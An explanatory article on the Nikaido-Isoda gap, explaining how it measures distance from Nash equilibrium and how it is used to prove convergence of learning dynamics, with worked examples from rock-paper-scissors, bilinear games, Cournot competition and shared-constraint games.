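# The Nikaido-Isoda gap: measuring distance from Nash equilibrium and proving that learning dynamics converge

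## Games, Nash equilibrium and learning dynamics

The Nikaido-Isoda gap measures how far the players of a game are from a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The gap adds up what each player could gain by such a change. The idea comes from *Note on non-cooperative convex game* (Nikaidô and Isoda, 1955), a paper on the existence of equilibria. Researchers now use the gap mostly to check how good a computed strategy is and to prove that players who keep adjusting their strategies end up at an equilibrium.

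Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, trace the notion of equilibrium to Cournot's work on markets with few sellers and, more directly, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on two-person games. John Nash gave it its general form in 1950 and 1951.

### Games and strategies

A game consists of n players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function u_i for each player i. A strategy profile z = (z_1, ..., z_n) lists one strategy per player, and u_i(z) is the payoff to player i when everyone plays z. If player i switches to w_i while the others keep to z, player i receives u_i(w_i, z_-i), where z_-i denotes the strategies of everyone except player i.

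In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same time. The loser pays 1 to the winner, and nobody pays anything after a tie. A matrix R records these payoffs, with a row for each move of one player, the row player, and a column for each move of the other, the column player. The entry R_ij is what the row player receives for playing move i against move j, so it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The column player receives the negative of that amount.

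Someone who always chooses rock plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the pure strategies, such as rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, written (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). If x lists the row player's probabilities and y the column player's, the row player's expected payoff is U(x, y) = xᵀRy, the sum of x_i R_ij y_j over all pairs of pure strategies. It is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x, which many later proofs rely on.

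Strategies don't have to be probabilities. In a second example, each player picks a number between −1 and 1. The player who picks x receives U(x, y) = xy and the player who picks y receives −xy, so the x-player wants the two signs to match and the y-player wants them to differ.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff against the others' current strategies. If the column player mixes (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), then rock earns the row player 0 on average, paper earns 1/4 and scissors loses 1/4, so paper is the best response. Against (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) every choice earns 0, so every strategy is a best response.

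A profile z is a Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, that is, if u_i(z) ≥ u_i(w_i, z_-i) for every player i and every alternative w_i. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that a profile z' "counters" z if each strategy in z' is a best response to z, so an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Nash showed that every game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The profiles that counter a given z form a convex set, and this set varies with z in a way that satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so some profile must counter itself. The proof does not give a method for finding an equilibrium.

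Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because for every pair of moves at least one player would do better by switching. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability 1/3.

Computers and learning players rarely reach an equilibrium exactly, so the approximate notion matters more in practice. An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the row player mixes evenly and the column player uses (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The row player could gain 1/4 by switching to paper, while the column player cannot gain anything, since every strategy earns 0 against an even mix. The profile is therefore a 1/4-equilibrium. Because ε is in units of payoff, it means little without the scale of the game. If every payoff were multiplied by ten, the same profile would be a 2.5-equilibrium. In *Improved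 Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of rescaling all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the example a 1/8-equilibrium.

### Zero-sum, general-sum and convex-concave games

In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so a single function U describes a two-player game, with x maximising it and y minimising it. A general-sum game has no such restriction. Suppose two friends each choose between two cafés without consulting each other. Both get 2 if they meet at the first, 1 if they meet at the second, and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium, but both friends do better at the first. Nash pointed out that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same at every equilibrium. He and Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for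 Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing a mixed equilibrium is intractable in general but efficient in the zero-sum case.

The maximiser's payoff at any equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is the value of the game. Its existence is the content of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite games with mixed strategies. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, work with a more general version. Let both strategy sets be convex, closed and bounded, and let U be continuous, concave in x and convex in y. Then

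max over x of min over y of U(x, y) = min over y of max over x of U(x, y).

The left side is the largest payoff the maximiser can guarantee, and the right side is the smallest payoff to which the minimiser can hold the maximiser. The equilibria, or saddle points, are the pairs (x, y) at which both players achieve their guarantees.

A convex-concave game is a two-player zero-sum game whose payoff is concave in the maximiser's strategy and convex in the minimiser's. Rock-paper-scissors with mixed strategies is one, because its payoff is linear in each player's strategy and a linear function is both concave and convex. Another is U(x, y) = xy, where the maximiser chooses x and the minimiser chooses y, both from [−1, 1]. The maximiser's best response is 1 when y is positive, −1 when y is negative, and any x when y is 0. The minimiser's best response is −1 when x is positive, 1 when x is negative,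 and any y when x is 0. The only saddle point is (0, 0), with value 0.

The equation can fail without the curvature conditions. Take U(x, y) = (x − y)² on the same square, so that the x-player tries to get away from the y-player. This function is convex in x, but the theorem requires concavity. A minimiser who knew x would copy it, so the left side of the equation is 0. A maximiser who knew y would move to the farther end of the interval, so the right side is 1, which the minimiser achieves at y = 0. The two sides differ, so the game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

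With more than two players the corresponding class is that of convex games, in which each strategy set is convex and each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Convex game*, such a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if the payoffs are also continuous and the strategy sets compact, which for sets of ordinary vectors means closed and bounded. (Some writers call the same games concave.)

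### Learning dynamics and what it means for them to converge

A learning dynamic is a rule by which players repeatedly revise their strategies based on past play. In discrete time, the players move in rounds. The classic example is fictitious play, introduced by Brown in 1951, in which each player chooses a best response in each round to the average of the opponent's past moves. Under the multiplicative weights update, each player multiplies the probability of every pure strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with that strategy's payoff in the latest round, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

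In continuous time a dynamic is a differential equation, or something close to one. In the best response dynamics, each player's strategy moves constantly toward a current best response:

dx/dt ∈ BR₁(y) − x, dy/dt ∈ BR₂(x) − y,

where BR₁(y) is the set of the maximiser's best responses to y and BR₂(x) the set of the minimiser's best responses to x. The sign ∈ stands in place of an equals sign because there may be several best responses to move toward. Hofbauer and Sorin describe the link to fictitious play. In round n + 1 the average of a player's moves shifts by 1/(n + 1) of the way toward a best response, so fictitious play is a step-by-step approximation of the continuous motion, with steps that shrink over time.

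These rules don't refer to an equilibrium, and whether the players reach one is a mathematical question that matters in practice. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, point out that self-play, in which programs improve by playing against each other or themselves, produced superhuman agents for Go, poker and Stratego. Whether the players reach an equilibrium depends on what "reach" means.

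The game U(x, y) = xy shows the difference between last-iterate and average-iterate convergence. If each player follows the slope of their own payoff, then dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. From a starting point at distance r ≤ 1 from the equilibrium (0, 0), the pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium forever at that distance. The last iterate, meaning the players' current strategies, therefore never gets closer to the equilibrium. The average iterate, meaning the time average of the strategies so far, tends to (0, 0) over time.

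Cai and colleagues recall the classical result that when both players of a zero-sum game use no-regret algorithms, the time average of their strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm is no-regret if its average shortfall per round against the best single fixed strategy shrinks to zero. The strategies themselves can still cycle or even behave chaotically, and Fasoulakis and colleagues report the same of several versions of multiplicative weights and of plain gradient methods. Methods that look ahead do better. The extra-gradient method, for example, takes a trial step, evaluates the payoffs there and then makes the real update, and its last iterate converges in zero-sum games.

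Convergence of the averages is enough to compute an equilibrium, since one can record the averages and use them. Predicting what the players will do at a given time requires convergence of the last iterate, because the average may be a strategy that nobody ever plays.

A weaker property is convergence in payoff, where the players' average payoff approaches the value of the game. The circling players above have this property, since their payoff xy swings between −r²/2 and r²/2 and averages 0. Hofbauer and Sorin prove that fictitious play also has it in convex-concave games, even though the moves themselves need not settle down. Convergence in payoff alone is poor evidence of equilibrium. Two players who both choose rock in every round have an average payoff of exactly 0, the value of the game, but either could win every round by switching to paper.

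### Why one number is needed

To prove convergence, or to decide when to stop a computation, one needs a quantity that is zero at equilibrium and nowhere else. Distance to the equilibrium would work in rock-paper-scissors, but in most games of interest the equilibrium is unknown, and finding it is the reason for running the algorithm. A game may also have several equilibria, as with the two friends choosing a café, and then it is unclear which one to measure from.

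Fasoulakis and colleagues use one quantity that depends on the equilibrium and one that does not. Part of their proof tracks the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between an equilibrium (x*, y*) and the current strategies. This works in the proof because it is enough that some equilibrium exists, but a person running the algorithm could not calculate the divergence without knowing x* and y*. They therefore use the duality gap, the two-player zero-sum form of the Nikaido-Isoda gap, as their "progress measure", since it requires only the payoff matrix and the current strategies.

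When a single agent minimises a cost, a falling cost is a sign of progress. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither a rise nor a fall in the payoff U means that the players are getting closer to equilibrium. However, anyone who knows the payoffs can compute how much each player would gain by switching to a best response. The gap is the sum of these gains, which were 1/4 and 0 in the earlier example. It is zero only when no player can gain by switching.

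### The 1955 paper and its later uses

Nikaidô and Isoda were after existence. Nash's 1950 theorem covered finite games with mixed strategies, and they extended it to convex games. Their device, which Kim and Kum (2005), in *Existence of Nash equilibria with C-convexity*, write out as a "total sum of payoff functions", is

H(w, z) = u_1(w_1, z_-1) + ... + u_n(w_n, z_-n).

Each term changes only one player's strategy, so the sum need not equal the total payoff at any profile. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if both players play rock in z and paper in w, then H(w, z) = 1 + 1 = 2, although the payoffs at every profile add up to zero.

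The sum turns n conditions into one. Suppose that z satisfies H(z, z) ≥ H(w, z) for every w. If w differs from z only in player i's strategy, all the other terms are equal and cancel, which leaves u_i(z) ≥ u_i(w_i, z_-i). This holds for every player i and every strategy w_i, so z is a Nash equilibrium.

It remains to show that such a z exists. Marchi, in *Another Note on Simple Stable Points in Topological Linear Spaces*, restates the theorem and its proof, which goes by contradiction:

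1. Suppose that every z has some w with H(w, z) > H(z, z). Because the set of profiles is compact and H is continuous in z, finitely many deviations w¹, ..., wᵐ are enough to beat every z.
2. Give each wᵏ the weight H(wᵏ, z) − H(z, z) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. Send z to the weighted average of the wᵏ.
3. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some z equals its own weighted average.
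4. At that z, only deviations that beat z have positive weight. H is concave in w, so its value at the average, H(z, z), is at least the average of the values H(wᵏ, z). All of those with positive weight exceed H(z, z), which is impossible.

The weights in step 2 already use the difference H(w, z) − H(z, z), which later authors call the Nikaido-Isoda function. The gap at z is the largest value of this function over all w. In 1955 the function was only a tool in a proof. Muu, Strodiot and Le recount that Ky Fan took up the underlying inequality in 1972 as a "minimax inequality", which made it a subject of study in its own right.

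The Nikaido-Isoda function was later used to compute equilibria. In *Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria*, Berridge and Krawczyk interpret each term of the function as one player's improvement from changing strategy alone. Their algorithm repeatedly averages the current strategy profile with the best responses to it, and stops when the gap, the largest possible sum of these improvements, falls below a chosen ε. In *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025) minimise the gap in games where players' costs are averages over random events and can only be estimated from samples.

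## How the gap is defined and how it certifies an equilibrium

Suppose the players of a game currently use the profile z, and let w = (w_1, ..., w_n) list one alternative strategy for each of them. The Nikaido-Isoda function adds up what each player would gain by switching to their alternative while everyone else keeps to z:

Ψ(z, w) = [u_1(w_1, z_-1) − u_1(z)] + ... + [u_n(w_n, z_-n) − u_n(z)].

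The gap is the largest value this sum can take for the current profile:

V(z) = max over w of Ψ(z, w).

The maximum exists if the strategy sets are closed and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. Otherwise one has to use the supremum, which may be infinite.

Each w_i appears in only one term of the sum, so, as Goktas and Greenwald (2022) point out in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, one can maximise the terms separately. Write g_i(z) for the most that player i can gain by deviating alone, which is the payoff of a best response minus the current payoff. Then

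V(z) = g_1(z) + ... + g_n(z).

Computing the gap therefore means solving n separate optimisation problems, one for each player. A profile w achieves the maximum exactly when each player's strategy in w is a best response to z.

### The certificate

The gap is never negative, because players can always keep their current strategies, so w = z is one of the candidates in the maximum, and Ψ(z, z) = 0. For the same reason, each g_i(z) is at least 0.

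The gap V(z) is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. Since V(z) is the sum of the non-negative gains g_i(z), it is zero only if every g_i(z) is zero. Then no player can gain by deviating alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium. Conversely, at an equilibrium every g_i(z) is zero, and so is their sum.

This argument doesn't require concavity, and it works for any number of players and any payoffs, even if the game has no equilibrium. For example, let U(x, y) = (x − y)² on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], where the maximiser chooses x and the minimiser chooses y. The maximiser can earn (1 + |y|)² by best responding to y, and the minimiser can reduce the payoff to 0 by setting y = x. The gap is therefore (1 + |y|)², which is always at least 1, so the game has no equilibrium.

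For approximate equilibria, compare the largest individual gain with the sum of the gains. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large:

max_i g_i(z) ≤ V(z) ≤ n · max_i g_i(z).

A profile is an ε-equilibrium exactly when its largest individual gain is at most ε. So V(z) ≤ ε implies that z is an ε-equilibrium, and every ε-equilibrium has V(z) ≤ nε. Neither bound can be improved in general. If only one player can gain, the gap equals that player's gain, and if all n players can gain the same amount, the gap is n times that amount. In a game with ten players, a gap of 0.01 guarantees that no player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating alone, but a 0.01-equilibrium may have a gap as large as 0.1.

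Showing that a profile is far from equilibrium is easier than showing that it is close. Any single w gives a lower bound, V(z) ≥ Ψ(z, w), so one profitable deviation proves that z is not an equilibrium. An upper bound requires exact best responses, or at least a limit on how much better they could be than the responses found. With imperfect responses, the computed gap is too small, which is a problem in games too large for exact computation.

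### The duality gap

In a two-player zero-sum game with payoff U(x, y), the two gains are

g_1 = max over x' of U(x', y) − U(x, y),
g_2 = U(x, y) − min over y' of U(x, y').

When they are added, the current payoff U(x, y) cancels:

V(x, y) = max over x' of U(x', y) − min over y' of U(x, y').

This is the duality gap, which Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2021) call the Nikaidô and Isoda error in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*. They use it for players who randomise over a continuum of strategies.

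The formula has a second reading. The first term is the most that the minimiser can lose by sticking to y, and the second is the least that the maximiser can receive by sticking to x. If the game has a value v, then v lies between the two numbers, so the gap is the length of an interval that must contain the value. Inserting v into the formula gives

V(x, y) = [max over x' of U(x', y) − v] + [v − min over y' of U(x, y')].

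The first bracket depends only on y and the second only on x, and each measures how far that strategy's guarantee falls short of the best possible guarantee. So if one run of an algorithm produces a good x and another run produces a good y, we can combine them without recomputing anything. This doesn't work in a general-sum game, because a player's gain usually depends on everyone's strategy.

If the game has no value, the smallest possible gap is the difference between the two sides of the minimax equation, min max U − max min U. For U(x, y) = (x − y)², this difference is 1, as calculated above. In optimisation, "duality gap" often means this difference between two optimal values, which depends on the problem, not on a particular pair (x, y).

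### Computing the gap in a matrix game

In a matrix game U(x, y) = xᵀRy, a mixed strategy earns the average of what its pure strategies earn, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. Some pure strategy is therefore always a best response, and the maximum over all mixed strategies reduces to a maximum over a finite list. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute Ry, which lists what each row earns against y, and take the largest entry.
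2. Compute Rᵀx, which lists what the row player receives from x against each column, and take the smallest entry.
3. Subtract: V(x, y) = max_i (Ry)_i − min_j (Rᵀx)_j.

In a game of rock-paper-scissors, the row player uses x = (1/2, 1/2, 0), never choosing scissors, and the column player uses y = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Every row earns 0 against y, so Ry = (0, 0, 0) and its largest entry is 0. With x, the row player receives 1/2 against rock, −1/2 against paper and 0 against scissors, so Rᵀx = (1/2, −1/2, 0) and its smallest entry is −1/2. The gap is 0 − (−1/2) = 0.5.

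The column player can gain 0.5 by switching to paper, but the flaw is in the row player's strategy, which guarantees only −1/2. The column player's even mix already guarantees the value of the game.

If the two players have unrelated payoff matrices A and B, their current payoffs no longer cancel, and the gap becomes max_i (Ay)_i + max_j (Bᵀx)_j − xᵀ(A + B)y.

### The gap of U(x, y) = xy

When both players choose from [−1, 1], the maximiser's best response to y earns |y|, and the minimiser's best response to x holds the payoff to −|x|. Hence

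V(x, y) = |x| + |y|.

The gap is zero only at (0, 0). At (1, 0) it is 1, because the minimiser could gain 1 by switching to −1. If the players follow the slopes of their own payoffs and circle the equilibrium at distance r, the gap swings between r and √2 · r forever.

### When the gap is convex

In a convex-concave game the duality gap is a convex function of the pair (x, y). Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, give a short proof:

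1. For each fixed x', the payoff U(x', y) is convex in y. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so max over x' of U(x', y) is convex in y.
2. For each fixed y', the payoff U(x, y') is concave in x. A minimum of concave functions is concave, so min over y' of U(x, y') is concave in x.
3. A convex function minus a concave function is convex.

The payoff usually has no such shape. The graph of xy is a saddle, while the graph of |x| + |y| is an upside-down pyramid with its lowest point at the equilibrium. In *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2025) give this contrast as their reason for running a descent method on the gap instead of on a player's payoff. The gradient does not exist at the pyramid's sharp edges, so some algorithms use a smoothed version of the gap.

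Convexity also implies that the gap of an average of profiles is at most the average of their gaps. For the circling players, every profile they visit has a gap of at least r, but the average of those profiles has a gap near zero.

Some games with more than two players also have convex gaps. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate matrix game against every other player but must use the same mixed strategy in all of them. Martin and Sandholm show that the gap is convex if the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. The gap is then the sum of the players' best-response payoffs minus that constant. Each best-response payoff is a maximum of functions that are linear in the other players' strategies, so it is convex.

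In general-sum games the gap need not be convex. Blagojević and Schütte (2026), in *Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games*, describe a game like that of the two friends and the cafés, in which each friend gets 5 if both go to an amusement park, 3 if both go camping, and 0 otherwise. Let each friend choose the park with probability p. Going to the park then earns 5p, camping earns 3(1 − p), and the current payoff is 5p² + 3(1 − p)². The gap is twice the difference between the better option and the current payoff:

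| p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The game has three equilibria, at p = 0, 0.375 and 1, and the gap is positive between them. A convex function that is never negative and is zero at two points must be zero everywhere between them, so the gap is not convex. The same is true in any game where the average of two equilibria is not an equilibrium. Averaging profiles with small gaps can therefore produce one with a large gap in this game, which cannot happen in convex-concave games.

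The gap counts only what each player can gain by changing strategy alone, so V = 0 when both friends go camping, although each would gain 2 if they moved to the park together. Blagojević and Schütte therefore define stronger "multilateral" equilibria, in which no joint change by a group of k players can benefit any of its members.

### A game with two firms

Two firms sell the same product. They bring q_1 and q_2 units to the market, each between 0 and 6, and the price is 12 − q_1 − q_2. If production costs nothing, firm i earns u_i = q_i(12 − q_1 − q_2). Firm 1's best response to q_2 is 6 − q_2/2 and earns the square of that amount, so its gain works out to (q_1 + q_2/2 − 6)². By symmetry,

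V(q_1, q_2) = (q_1 + q_2/2 − 6)² + (q_2 + q_1/2 − 6)².

Both squares are zero only at q_1 = q_2 = 4, where each firm earns 16. The gap is convex here even though the game is not zero-sum, and Goktas and Greenwald list such games, known as Cournot competition, among the well-behaved cases.

Suppose both firms bring 3 units, so that the price is 6 and each earns 18. Either firm could earn 20.25 by bringing 4.5 units instead, a gain of 2.25. The profile is therefore a 2.25-equilibrium, and its gap is 4.5, the largest value the bound nε allows. Written with best-response payoffs, the gap is 20.25 + 20.25 − 36, where 36 is the firms' current total payoff. That total would be zero in a zero-sum game, where the gap is the duality gap, but omitting it here would give 40.5.

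Both firms earn more at (3, 3) than at the equilibrium, where the gap is zero, so a smaller gap does not mean higher payoffs. Marrinan and colleagues also warn against reading the gap as the amount by which total payoffs would improve if all players switched to their best responses at once. If both firms moved from 3 to 4.5 units, the price would fall to 3 and each would earn 13.5. Their combined profit would fall by 9, although V = 4.5 at (3, 3).

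### Rescaling the payoffs

Like ε, the gap is measured in units of payoff, so multiplying every payoff by a positive constant multiplies the gap by the same constant. Adding a constant to a player's payoff does not change the gap. When payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as Fasoulakis and colleagues do, the rock-paper-scissors gap of 0.5 becomes 0.25. The gap of a matrix game cannot exceed the largest entry of the matrix minus the smallest, so dividing by that range gives a number between 0 and 1, which is easier to compare across games.

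In a general-sum game one can also rescale each player's payoffs separately, and this can change which profiles have smaller gaps. In the game with two firms, (4, 5) and (5, 4) both have a gap of 1.25. At (4, 5) firm 1 could gain 0.25 and firm 2 could gain 1, and at (5, 4) these gains are swapped. If firm 1's profits are expressed in a currency worth a tenth as much, the gaps become 3.5 and 10.25, because the sum gives firm 1's gains ten times as much weight. The equilibrium doesn't move.

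### Names and factors of n

Research on computer game playing calls the gap NashConv or exploitability, but papers define exploitability in two ways. *ApproxED* uses both terms for the full sum, and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses exploitability the same way. In *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library of games and learning algorithms, NashConv is the sum and exploitability is the sum divided by the number of players. The rock-paper-scissors profile above therefore has a NashConv of 0.5, but its exploitability is 0.5 or 0.25 depending on the definition.

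Poker results may also be given in milliblinds per hand, where a milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, one of the forced bets. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing published results, therefore converts all its figures to a single measure before comparing them.

The meaning of "ε-equilibrium" varies in the same way. *OpenSpiel* requires that each player's gain be at most ε. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues require in their main results that the whole gap be at most ε, which is stricter. In the game U(x, y) = xy, each player can gain 3/8 at (1/2, −1/4), so this profile is a 3/8-equilibrium under the first definition and a 3/4-equilibrium under the second.

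Another easy mistake is forgetting to subtract k when the players' payoffs add up to a constant k other than zero. If a win in rock-paper-scissors counts 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0, then k = 1. The two best-response payoffs add up to 1 at the equilibrium, so the gap is 0 only after subtracting k.

Papers on optimisation often state the gap for players who minimise costs, and reverse the order of each subtraction so that a positive term still means an improvement. *A Regularized Nikaido-Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (2026) notes that some authors call Ψ the Ky Fan function. Goktas and Greenwald call it cumulative regret. Like Martin and Sandholm, they use "regret" to mean the gain available to a player at one profile, not the shortfall over many rounds that defines no-regret algorithms.

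### Unbounded strategy sets

Suppose U(x, y) = xy and both players can choose any real number. Whenever y is not zero, the maximiser can gain without limit by moving x further in the direction that matches y's sign. The minimiser can also gain without limit whenever x is not zero. The gap is therefore infinite everywhere except at (0, 0), as *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2022) observes. It identifies the equilibrium but cannot measure progress towards it, since (0.001, 0.001) and (1000, 1000) have the same gap.

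On unbounded sets, the gap can be finite away from saddle points. For U(x, y) = y² − x² on the whole plane, each player's best response is always 0, and the gap is x² + y². *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (2026) states as a general rule that the gap is infinite at such points, which is too strong.

The usual remedy is a restricted gap, which takes the maximum over x' in a bounded set D_x and the minimum over y' in a bounded set D_y. *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) traces this idea to Nesterov's work from 2007. For U(x, y) = xy with both sets equal to [−c, c], the restricted gap is c(|x| + |y|), which is finite but depends on c.

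A restricted gap of zero guarantees a saddle point if the profile lies in the interior of D_x × D_y, but not necessarily if it lies on the boundary. For example, let the payoff be xy, let both sets be [1, 2], and consider the profile (2, 1). The maximiser would like a larger x and the minimiser a smaller y, but both are already at the edge of their sets. The restricted gap is therefore 2 · 1 − 2 · 1 = 0, although (2, 1) is far from the equilibrium.

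One therefore needs sets that contain the algorithm's whole path with some margin. *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* notes that this is especially hard to guarantee for algorithms that use random samples, because there is often no proof that their iterates stay within a fixed bounded region. *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* avoids the difficulty by centring the set of deviations on the current profile, so the set moves with the players. For U(x, y) = xy and a disc of radius c, the gap is then c times the distance from (x, y) to the equilibrium.

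### Shared constraints

So far, the strategies available to each player have not depended on the others' choices. In some games the players' choices constrain one another, as when several companies share a gas pipeline. A generalized Nash equilibrium of such a game is a profile that satisfies the constraints and from which no player can gain by switching alone to another strategy that satisfies them.

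Suppose two companies share a pipe that carries at most 1 unit. Company 1 sends z_1 and earns z_1, while company 2 sends z_2 and earns 2z_2. Every division that fills the pipe is a generalized equilibrium, because neither company can send more unless the other sends less.

The gap now depends on which deviations w we allow. If each company can use whatever capacity the other leaves free, so that w_1 ≤ 1 − z_2 and w_2 ≤ 1 − z_1, then V(z) = 3(1 − z_1 − z_2), which is zero exactly when the pipe is full. If instead w itself must fit through the pipe, so that w_1 + w_2 ≤ 1, then the maximum of w_1 + 2w_2 is 2 and the gap is 2 − z_1 − 2z_2. This is zero only at (0, 1), where company 2 uses the whole pipe. At the equal split (1/2, 1/2) it is 0.5, even though the equal split is also an equilibrium.

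Blagojević and Schütte (2025), in *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem*, prove in general that, with the fixed joint set of deviations, a gap of zero implies a generalized equilibrium, but a generalized equilibrium may have a positive gap. Profiles where this gap is zero are called variational or normalized equilibria. They depend on the units of payoff. If company 1 earned 3z_1, the only one would be (1, 0).

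Neither set of deviations contains the other, as *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (2025) also notes. At (0.2, 0.2), the first option allows w = (0.8, 0.8), which would overfill the pipe, but excludes (1, 0), which the fixed joint set allows. Goktas and Greenwald prefer the fixed set because it does not change with z, which makes finding an equilibrium an ordinary min-max problem. However, this approach can find only variational equilibria.

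Under either option, one first has to check that z itself satisfies the constraints, because the proof that V ≥ 0 relied on w = z being an allowed deviation. At (0.8, 0.8), which exceeds the pipe's capacity, the first formula gives −1.8.

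## What a small gap says about distance from equilibrium

A strategy profile can be close to equilibrium in two senses: its gap can be small, so that the players have little to gain by deviating, or its distance can be small, so that a slight change of strategies would turn it into an exact equilibrium. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate measures of closeness. Researchers often call the gap itself a distance, though. *Mirror Descent-Ascent for mean-field min-max problems* (Lascu, Majka and Szpruch, 2024), for instance, introduces it as the usual measure of distance between a pair of strategies and an equilibrium.

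Let dist(z) be the Euclidean distance ‖z − z*‖ from the profile z to the nearest equilibrium z*. Rescaling the payoffs changes the gap but not dist(z), so any inequality between the two needs a constant that depends on the game. A profile near an equilibrium has a small gap, which is easy to show. Proving that a profile with a small gap is near an equilibrium needs stronger assumptions, and the constants can make the resulting bound very weak.

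### Upper bounds from the distance

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its value by at most L · d. Suppose that Ψ(z, w) is L-Lipschitz in z for every fixed w. If each of the n payoffs is ℓ-Lipschitz, then L = 2nℓ will do, because Ψ is a sum of n differences between two payoffs. Let z* be the equilibrium nearest to z. For every w,

Ψ(z, w) ≤ Ψ(z*, w) + L · dist(z) ≤ L · dist(z),

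since Ψ(z*, w) is at most V(z*) = 0. Taking the largest value over w gives V(z) ≤ L · dist(z).

For matrix games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Fasoulakis and colleagues use a version that adds up the absolute differences between probabilities, written ‖·‖₁:

V(x, y) ≤ ‖x − x*‖₁ + ‖y − y*‖₁.

Replacing y* by y changes the expected payoff of each row by at most ‖y − y*‖₁, so the row player's best response earns at most that much more than the value of the game. The same applies to the column player. In the rock-paper-scissors example with x = (1/2, 1/2, 0) and an opponent who mixes evenly, the rescaled gap is 0.25 and the bound is 2/3.

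On unbounded strategy sets L may be infinite, as it is for U(x, y) = xy when both players can choose any real number.

### The residual

The next bound uses only the players' gradients at the current profile, so it doesn't require computing best responses. Let F(z) list, for each player, the gradient of u_i with respect to that player's own strategy. Each gradient points in the direction in which that player's payoff rises fastest. In the game U(x, y) = xy, F(x, y) = (y, −x).

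At an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy sets, F(z) = 0. On the boundary, F(z) may also point out of the set, since a player cannot follow it there. Call a vector a outward at z if a · (w − z) ≤ 0 for every profile w. The residual is the part of the gradient that remains after subtracting the best-fitting outward vector:

r(z) = min over outward a of ‖F(z) − a‖.

In the interior, the only outward vector is 0, so r(z) = ‖F(z)‖. At the corner (1, 1) of the game U(x, y) = xy, F = (1, −1). The maximiser would gain by raising x, but x is already at its upper limit, so the outward vector a = (1, 0) cancels the first entry of F. The minimiser can still lower y, so the second entry remains and the residual is 1.

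In a game where each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, V(z) ≤ D · r(z), where D is the diameter of the strategy set, meaning the largest distance between two profiles. The proof has three steps:

1. A concave function lies below its tangents, so player i gains at most ∇_i u_i(z) · (w_i − z_i) by switching to w_i.
2. Adding these inequalities over the players gives Ψ(z, w) ≤ F(z) · (w − z).
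3. Let a be the outward vector that achieves the minimum in r(z). Since a · (w − z) ≤ 0, the right side is at most (F(z) − a) · (w − z), which is at most r(z) · D.

So in such games, any point with zero residual is an equilibrium. At (1, 1) the gap is 2, and the bound is 2√2 · 1 ≈ 2.83.

A small gap does not imply a small residual. If a single player maximises x on [0, 1], the gap at x = 0.999 is 0.001 but the residual is 1, and the residual drops to 0 only at x = 1. The natural residual ‖z − P(z + F(z))‖, where P sends each point to the nearest profile in the strategy set, avoids this jump and equals 0.001 at x = 0.999. The gap satisfies a similar bound in terms of the natural residual, with D + ‖F(z)‖ in place of D.

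The bound improves when payoffs are curved. A function is μ-strongly concave if it lies below each of its tangents by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. If each payoff is μ-strongly concave in the player's own strategy, step 1 gains the term −(μ/2)‖w_i − z_i‖². With d = ‖w − z‖, the argument then gives

Ψ(z, w) ≤ r(z) · d − (μ/2)d².

The right side is largest at d = r(z)/μ, so

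V(z) ≤ r(z)²/(2μ) ≤ ‖F(z)‖²/(2μ).

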